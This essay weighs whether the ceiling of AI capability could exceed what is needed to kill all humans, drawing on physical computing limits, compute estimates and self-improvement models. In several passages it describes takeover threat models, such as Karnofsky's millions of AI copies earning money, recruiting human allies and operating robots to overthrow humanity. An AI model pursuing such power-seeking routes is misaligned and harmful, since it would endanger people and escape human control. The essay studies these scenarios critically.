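# How high the ceiling of AI capability lies, and whether it is high enough for AI to eliminate humanity

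## What the question asks and what would have to be true

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being. *The Problem* (2024), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. The forecast depends on MIRI's claim that "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, as they have electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

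The height of the ceiling matters because a low enough ceiling would settle the question. If the most capable AI that anyone could ever build were too weak to kill everyone, no AI could eliminate humanity, whatever its aims and whoever gave it orders. If that AI were strong enough, safety would have to depend on something else, such as what AI systems aim at or who can switch them off.

Writers on the subject often treat whether an AI would want to harm people as a separate question. MIRI makes separate claims about what a superintelligence would be motivated to do and what it would be able to do. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems are, for some odd reason, trying to overthrow humanity, and then considers only whether they would succeed. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen,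 Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the argument differently, into the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity could survive if scientific barriers kept AI from ever becoming that powerful, which they call a technical plateau. A low enough ceiling on AI capability would be a plateau that further research could not overcome.

### Ceilings, headroom and the extinction threshold

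Capability means what an AI can do, at one task or across many. "An AI" may be one running program or many copies working together, in which case its capability is what the copies can do together. The capability ceiling is the highest capability that any AI could reach, at a given task or overall, under stated limits such as the laws of physics or a fixed supply of computing power. Headroom is the gap between what humanity can do at a task and the ceiling for that task. The extinction threshold is the level of capability at which an AI could cause the death of every human despite resistance.

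*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. The paper distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might remain numerous and prosperous but have no real say over the future. Loss of control, when humans can no longer stop or correct AI systems, could also happen with everyone still alive.

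The threshold for eliminating humanity need not lie above the level of human civilisation, because killing may be easier than defending. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, lays out the standard argument for danger and includes the possibility that minds only slightly better than ours might come up with highly destructive ideas. In that case, AI could reach the threshold even if the ceiling is only modestly above human level. Anything that makes people harder to kill raises the threshold.

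How much headroom AI has left depends on how capability is measured. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and that even an agreed ranking of AI systems would leave open what numbers to attach to them. For example, a system that gets 99 tasks in 100 right has one percentage point of headroom left when measured by accuracy, but infinite headroom when measured by the average time it runs before making a mistake, because a perfect system never makes one. A claim of "vast headroom" therefore means little until somebody names the task and the measure. For extinction, the measure that matters is how far extra skill changes who wins.

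Headroom can be small for two reasons. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could only draw with a careful child. Other tasks, called low-ceiling tasks, are so hard that even an ideal reasoner could do little better than people do. Weather forecasts, for example, lose their value after about ten days because the atmosphere is chaotic and small measurement errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, bound only by physics, so that any limit they find also applies to every weaker machine.

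A low ceiling on one task may not mean a low ceiling on AI capability overall. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that falling short of omniscience is different from having little headroom above humans, and added that a capable planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. That seems right, since a general who cannot forecast next month's weather can still pick a campaign that works in rain.

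Grace sorts tasks in a similar way, and adds that headroom is also low where people already enjoy most of the possible value, as with forks. Grace thinks large headroom is more likely where thinking time is the bottleneck and speed is valuable, or where people use clumsy mental methods, as in arithmetic. It is also likely in competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than the opponent. Competitive tasks matter most here because killing people who resist is a contest. Greater skill remains an advantage for as long as the other side fights back, even if neither side is close to perfect.

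### One expert or eight billion people

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. He called the resulting rapid growth in capability an intelligence explosion.

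Good compares machines with any *man*, however clever. An AI that set out to eliminate humanity would face armies, laboratories, public health services, power companies and several billion people with computers, which together are much harder to beat than one expert. Grace argues this point with two imaginary people. Alice is a stone-age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water. Bob is an average twenty-first-century American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes almost entirely from what other people discovered, wrote down and organised.

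The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. Grace estimates that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. People also keep becoming more capable by using AI tools, so an autonomous system should be compared with humanity plus whatever AI people can direct. A system that would have astonished people in 2015 may have only a small advantage over people who own similar software.

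AI could also threaten humanity as many systems rather than a single mind, and Karnofsky's argument on his blog Cold Takes doesn't require any of them to be superintelligent. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could then earn money to rent more machines. The figure comes from one admittedly simplified model, and the copies would start with no factories or soldiers. But it answers the objection that humans would far outnumber AIs. If Karnofsky is right, AIs could together rival a civilisation without any one of them being much cleverer than a person.

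In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* sets out. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

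The three forms have different strengths. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The collective form is much better suited to work that divides into independent parts. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks.

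Karnofsky's army of copies is a collective superintelligence, or close to one. MIRI combines the forms. Its minimum case is a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing roughly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up in proportion, but expects the scientists to avoid much of the delay by simulating more and testing less. Human civilisation is already a collective intelligence, with enormous knowledge but slow reactions. An AI would have to exceed it in speed, quality of thought or size.

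Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, but questions whether they would have the same standing in society. A person gets power from society through a job, a bank account, legal rights and other people's trust, and humans may decline to give these to machines.

### Why there are several ceilings

AI has more than one possible ceiling, though people speak of "the" ceiling. Ord, whose main subject is how fast AI could grow by improving itself, lists six places where that growth might stop.

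- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still lose a game that started out unbalanced enough.
- Resources limit how much intelligence anyone can run. The solar system has one star and the galaxy has about 200 billion, so an AI confined to one sun might be less capable than one with a galaxy to draw on, and spreading outwards is slow.
- Each kind of hardware has its own best case. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the computing that physics allows from the same resources.
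- So does each kind of algorithm. Neural networks, the programs behind today's leading AI systems, learn from examples, and even the best of them might waste most of the computing power they run on.
- Training data can run out or leave things out, especially knowledge that nobody puts into words. Grace mentions the factory, which embodies years of intellectual work that even its owner may have no written record of.
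- Growth can stall earlier still, through some weakness in the AI that starts the process. An AI that kept rewriting the software around itself and never changed its underlying model would, Ord expects, make some gains and then stop.

At any given time, the lowest of these ceilings limits what AI can do. They also differ in how long they last. Limits of physics are permanent, but the ceiling on silicon chips matters only until engineers build something else, and better data could remove a gap in training. If a sceptic shows that neural networks will plateau, we learn something about the next few years or decades, but perhaps nothing about what AI could ever do. Enthusiasts sometimes cite the ultimate limits of physics, but real systems may never get near them. Ord warns against assuming, as people sometimes do, that an intelligence explosion would continue all the way to perfect rationality,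 when it might level off far below.

A list of limits also doesn't show that any of them is close to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss this in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence is not one quantity, that progress can plateau, and that smarter systems do not always gain power in proportion. They add that human intelligence has plenty of limits too, yet it got people to the moon and left chimpanzees far behind. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the limits are near just because they exist, but it doesn't establish how far away they are.

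### The argument in steps

Stripped of motive, the case that AI could eliminate humanity needs four things to be true.

| Step | Claim | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | The best possible AI would far outdo human civilisation at the abilities that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion and engineering | Physical limits on computing; comparisons of brains with machines; proofs that some problems defeat any reasoner |
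| Attainment | AI systems can actually get there, without stalling at a lower ceiling | AI results in mathematics and algorithms; measured performance in persuasion, forecasting and practical work |
| Conversion | Ability turns into physical power, such as money, machines, weapons and human allies | Games in which the stronger player starts with less material; tests of practical work |
| Threshold | That power is enough to kill everyone despite resistance | Studies of what extinction would take, including one by the research organisation RAND |

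Surveys and forecasts do not fit in any one row because they record what people believe about the whole chain, usually including a guess about motive.

One piece of evidence can bear on two steps at once. When an AI beats every human at a task, that shows both that better-than-human performance was possible and that a machine could achieve it, but only for that task. Evidence from physical limits is much more general, and so vaguer. It may show that matter can support far more computing than a brain performs without showing that the extra computing would make an AI any better at, say, running a war.

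Readers are most likely to take for granted the conversion of ability into influence. Grace doubts that intelligence reliably wins out over other advantages. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Among people, an IQ of 130 goes with perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra income, which is far from control over everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki say that before ability has large effects, a system also needs freedom to act without approval at each stage, access to tools and systems, the means to keep operating, and competence at strategy. A system might be superb at mathematics and still have no influence beyond the office where people use it.

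Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that AI systems could earn money, recruit human helpers and operate robots remotely. He asks readers to imagine a population of skilled people on another planet, as large as ours, trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. He thinks we ought to worry about them whether or not they have bodies. The elephant comparison is weaker than it looks, because elephants do not design tools or make plans against gnats. The income figures have a similar weakness, because they only compare people within the narrow human range. But we cannot tell from either reply how quickly ability becomes power when people are trying to prevent it.

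The threshold step also needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, nor collapse extinction. People live scattered across the planet, some depend very little on modern infrastructure, and survivors adapt. Anyone who argues for extinction has to explain how the last survivors would die.

Because every step has to hold, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 41 per cent for all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are only an illustration, and the calculation is easy to misuse if the steps are judged in isolation. An AI with enough headroom to do centuries of research in a month would make conversion and threshold much more likely than they look on their own. There may also be other routes to the same outcome,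 such as a narrow system that helps a human group build a weapon.

Proof that the overall ceiling lies below the extinction threshold would be enough to refute the argument, but proof that it lies far above would establish only one of the four steps. The other three would remain open, including whether any AI that people actually build could reach the threshold.

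## Physical limits on computing power and how near AI could get to them

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but physicists can calculate the most computing a joule of energy could support. People who estimate how much further AI could improve therefore often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A program that gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic raises effective compute tenfold, just as ten times as many chips would. They give their estimates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six means a millionfold increase.

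### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, of IBM, worked out that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. One bit of memory holds either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder that leaves the memory has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The smallest possible amount is

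E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, roughly 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule can therefore pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures and no more.

AI chips do arithmetic, so the limit on bit erasures has to be converted into a limit on operations. This conversion comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases eight bits, plus a few more along the way. Forethought rounds this to ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, so the limit is about three million times higher, or about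 6.5 orders of magnitude.

At 10¹³ operations per joule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 10¹³ joules, or nearly 3 gigawatt-hours. At Landauer's limit it would use less than one kilowatt-hour, about what an electric oven uses in half an hour.

Nobody knows how to build a chip like that. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, which covers only two of the six orders of magnitude. On Earth, cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit. A colder chip needs less energy for each erasure, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

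Reversible computing could get around Landauer's limit, which applies only to steps that destroy information. A reversible chip would keep enough information at every step to run that step backwards. It could work out an answer, copy it, and run the calculation in reverse to clear its memory without erasing anything. The chip would need extra memory and extra steps, and it would have to run slowly to waste little heat. Forethought thinks reversible computing could conceivably raise the ceiling but doesn't say by how much.

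### Forethought's estimates

Chips are one of three things that Forethought expects AI to improve. The others are software and the number of chips that industry produces.

Forethought's software estimate starts from the computing that a human brain does over a lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ operations. It assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, supposing that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that model were about as useful as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computing to learn, so software efficiency could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Human learning also falls short of the ideal, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought allows another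 four to ten orders of magnitude for these shortcomings, a range it takes from earlier work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought uses available energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI chips by a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

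So software alone could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together by 18, and all three by 23 on Earth or 32 using all of the Sun's energy output. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The essay also leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

The energy figures matter less to the risk of extinction than their size suggests. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, so a 3,000-fold increase would require capturing about a third of that sunlight. An AI that could do this against people's wishes would already have taken over most of the Earth's surface, which would have settled whether it could defeat humanity. The room for improvement that matters before that point is mostly in software and chip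 technology.

### Reworking the software figure

Figures from 2026 suggest that Forethought's earlier guess of 10²⁹ was much too high, at least for one leading company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer.

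If Forethought's calculation uses 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁹, the gap between the model and a human learner shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. Adding the same four to ten orders of magnitude for the brain's own shortcomings leaves software with 6 to 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, with a midpoint of 9. All the running totals fall by three orders of magnitude.

| Source of growth | Forethought's estimate (orders of magnitude) | Forethought's running total | Running total with 10²⁶ operations |
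|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 | 15 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 23 | 20 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 9 | 32 | 29 |

The new sum assumes that a 2026 Claude model is roughly equal to one educated person, although such models know far more than anyone and still do some things worse. If they are less capable than a person, more headroom remains than the table gives, and if they are more capable, less remains. The sum also applies a figure for Claude to an estimate about GPT-6, and takes 10²⁶ as typical when it is an upper bound for most models and may be too low for the largest. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the biggest models to have used more, and used a guess of 3 × 10²⁶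 for one of them. That would make the software midpoint 9.5, while a model that needed only 10²⁵ would make it 8.

None of this changes the ceiling. The lower number means that AI companies already have better software than Forethought expected, so they have less left to gain. The correction of three orders of magnitude is also smaller than the original uncertainty, because the allowance for the brain's shortcomings is a judgement that ranges from four to ten orders of magnitude. A billionfold improvement in software is a reasonable middle guess, but the same method would allow a millionfold or a trillionfold one.

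### What more computing buys

A billion times as much effective compute doesn't make an AI a billion times as capable. Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each step and checks every sequence of them. Looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much work, so a billion times as much compute lets it look nine steps further. A clever planner would skip most of the sequences, but that saving is already included in the software gain. On low-ceiling tasks such as long-range weather forecasting, the extra compute may barely improve performance.

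Capability also depends on what developers spend the computing on. They train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability tests. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which was larger, predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, so better prediction didn't guarantee a more capable system.

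Extra computing power can also be used to run more copies of an AI, and the return is then closer to proportional. With a thousand times the computing power, a company can run about a thousand times as many AI workers. This helps most with work that divides into independent parts. A proof that is too hard for any one copy may be too hard for all of them together. In a conflict, more copies would help with surveillance, hacking and persuasion even if none of them became smarter.

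This difference explains how a measure of AI progress could go to infinity while ability didn't. In several recent models of an intelligence explosion, the quantity that grows is computational efficiency. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because infinite efficiency would provide unlimited work by AI researchers of fixed ability. Even a measure that tracks skill can mislead. For example, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity when an AI's accuracy rises from 99 to 100 per cent.

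### Ord's model of self-improvement

Limits of physics tell us how much room there is. Whether AI would come near those limits depends on how far it could improve itself before progress stalled. Ord starts from the equation that most researchers use:

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is the AI's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. When r equals 1, growth is exponential. When r is between 0 and 1, growth continues but is slower than exponential. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

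In the version that economists favour, r depends on two obstacles to research. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The number λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, any gain in software efficiency also increases the number of AI researchers, and r equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, for example, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.2 and explosive growth, while a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.8 and slow growth.

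Ord objects that the equation in this standard picture treats improvement as continuous, when in reality it comes in rounds. One AI helps design the next, which must be trained before it can start work. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot reach infinity by any date.

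For a singularity, the time each generation takes must shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers need two years to double computing speed, and the faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that after four years they have doubled it infinitely often. If the generations instead took 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, the total time would grow without limit and no singularity would come, however large the gain in each generation. Ord proves that the gains per generation hardly matter and can even shrink, as long as their sum is unlimited.

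Nobody expects the rounds to become infinitely short, because training a model takes time and building a new generation of chips takes longer. Ord therefore describes growth in several phases. While AI gets better at research and the rounds get shorter, capability may grow faster than exponentially. This phase probably ends when nobody can shorten the rounds any further. Eventually capability levels off at some upper limit, which makes the whole curve S-shaped. The simplest equation for an S-shaped curve is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is capability and K is the height of the plateau. The second term is tiny at first, but it grows until it cancels the first at A = K, where growth stops.

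A fixed stock of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best, so a plateau certainly exists. But the equations don't determine its height, K, and Ord points out that even a brief period of explosive growth could cover many orders of magnitude. An AI could therefore end up far above the extinction threshold even if a singularity is impossible.

### What could stall progress earlier

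AIs that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think them up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. In this model, if AI provided a thousand times as much labour and computing power for experiments stayed the same, progress would be about 45 times as fast (1,000^0.55).

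Past progress may also be a poor guide to what AI could do without more chips. Some software improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10 per cent in a small run and makes a much larger one four times as efficient. If training runs grew while researchers were measuring such gains, the measurements exaggerate what better software would achieve on a fixed stock of computers. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computing power doesn't grow much in that time. This is a guess, since the companies' data is private, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

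Data could be a harder limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude in six years. At that rate, nine orders of magnitude would take more than thirty years. But these were very small training runs, and Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make much larger runs possible. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies, which would add up to nine orders of magnitude in nine years if nothing slowed them down. The internet is not growing fast enough to keep supplying better data, so further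 gains depend largely on whether text written by AI can take its place, which Patel and Han didn't test.

### Diminishing returns and the acceleration of 2026

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case for a stall in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and that ability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Computer chips are a standard example, since each doubling of their power has taken more researchers than the one before. In Ord's equation, this corresponds to a large β. Thorstad concludes that we shouldn't expect self-improving AI to keep accelerating until it far exceeds human ability.

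A finding from November 2026 seems to point the other way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed how well OpenAI's models predict text before reinforcement learning, as measured by log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

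*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, from late 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This means that the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose from about 40 to 47 per cent.

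An acceleration like this is surprising if returns on research are diminishing. But Thorstad's claim is about how much progress people get for a given amount of effort, and the chart plots progress against dates rather than effort. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without that, the faster fall could come from better ideas, more computing, more AI labour or all of them.

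The acceleration might also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then solved the problem and used two years of saved-up research at once. The earlier figures fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so later progress looks fast by comparison. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

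Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell by about 0.031 a year until November 2026, when an unreleased model reached 0.225. The two companies use different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of less than two. This supports gw's view that much of the sevenfold jump was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's progress didn't slow down either, which is evidence against a simple story of diminishing returns.

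Nobody can reliably predict how much a given fall in loss will improve a model's abilities. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss began falling four to ten times faster, but Radar Digital reports that capability scores sped up much less. During the years when the loss was almost flat, OpenAI's models still became much more capable through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's figures on computing are harder for Thorstad to explain. According to 机器之心, Kaplan believes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability, and that a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. That is progress without larger training runs, but it still requires a lot of computing. Anthropic also uses computing for experiments and to produce training data, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

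Even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, they slow AI's improvement without capping it. In Ord's equation, an r of 1/2 gives no explosion, but capability still grows with the square of time and eventually passes any finite level unless something else stops it. Slower growth would give people more time to notice trouble and prepare defences, but it would not put the ceiling below the extinction threshold.

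## Arguments from the design of human and artificial minds

Physics allows far more computation than a brain performs, but more computation doesn't always bring more ability. People who think humans are far below the limit of AI capability also base their argument on a comparison of how evolution made human minds and how engineers make artificial ones.

### What evolution left undone

Natural selection keeps small changes that help an animal leave more offspring. It can't plan ahead, so it only reaches designs through a series of steps that are each useful. No such series leads to steel bones or wheels for limbs, so no animal has them, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. The example comes from MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky's response to an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet.

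A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, and a wider canal would make it harder to walk upright. MIRI believes that this held back the evolution of larger human brains. Brains also use a lot of energy, which presumably limits the number of neurons in other primates, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*. By contrast, a company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips.

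AI has other advantages. MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that computers can have much larger memories. Each child also needs years of schooling to learn what other people already know, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI in full. MIRI concludes that AI probably won't stay for long at the level of the best human scientists and engineers.

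Human ability partly reflects the pelvis and diet of one line of African apes, so it would be an odd coincidence if AI stopped at the same level. This is much weaker evidence about how far AI could go. Elephants have about 251 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as people, but only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex (*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*), so size helps only if the design makes use of it. Faster transistors also do not give equally fast thoughts, because a large AI model performs many billions of operations to produce one word.

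In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) adds that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. That is true of dogs, but faster thinking would help scientists, who can already do the work and are short of time. Their progress would still speed up less than their thinking. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computers, and suggests that progress might be only 50 times as fast.

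### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind takes a more cautious position. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The paper assumes that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable human, and supports this with three claims.

They first point out that machines already far outperform people at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. The best chess program had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 3643 in 2024. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 761 points gives an expected score of

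1 / (1 + 10^(−761/400)) = 0.988

or 98.8 per cent of the available points. The figure is rough, because programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools of players, but nobody doubts who would win.

Shah and colleagues also claim that AI systems are becoming more general. Older programs such as Deep Blue, which played chess, could do only one task, while language models translate, write code and answer science questions. If the trend continues, AI should surpass people at more and more tasks. They admitted in 2025 that most general systems were still well below experts at many tasks, though later models are much better, especially at mathematics.

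Finally, they say they looked for a principled reason why AI should stop at the level of the best humans and didn't find one. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". It has some support, because many of the superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so whatever limits human players or scientists need not limit the machines.

DeepMind's argument is easier to defend than MIRI's because it assumes only that AI capability doesn't stop at the level of the best humans. A safety plan has to consider that possibility even if it is uncertain. But the assumption would hold whether AI became slightly better than the best human at every task or a million times better, so it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to later research, though they mention that AI with human abilities, running in larger numbers and at higher speed, could achieve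 things that humans don't.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Neither argument shows whether a better mind would have much more power. Yudkowsky addresses that question by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees. The human brain is otherwise much like that of other primates, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Yet humans have been to the moon and largely determine where chimpanzees survive.

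If a threefold difference in neurons put humans so far beyond chimpanzees, an AI with a hundred times the capacity of a human brain might be as far beyond us. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to test other people's arguments. For example, someone may claim that intelligence brings little power because every animal depends on its environment. Chimpanzees and humans both depend on theirs, so the claim would also imply that humans can't be much more powerful than chimpanzees, which is false.

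The comparison between apes and humans works well as a test for bad arguments, but it is weaker as a forecast because it extrapolates a trend from a single step. That step may have crossed a threshold, such as the ability to use language, that can only be crossed once. Similarly, learning to read changes a person's life in a way that later learning to read three times as fast does not.

Experiments with children give some support to the idea of a threshold. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes work by Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but far better on social ones. Human adults would beat chimpanzees at both, but the early difference lies in dealing with other people, which includes learning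 from them.

### Power from accumulated culture

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, believes that learning from others explains most of human success. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich* (2025) that Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years. European explorers stranded in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years regularly starved.

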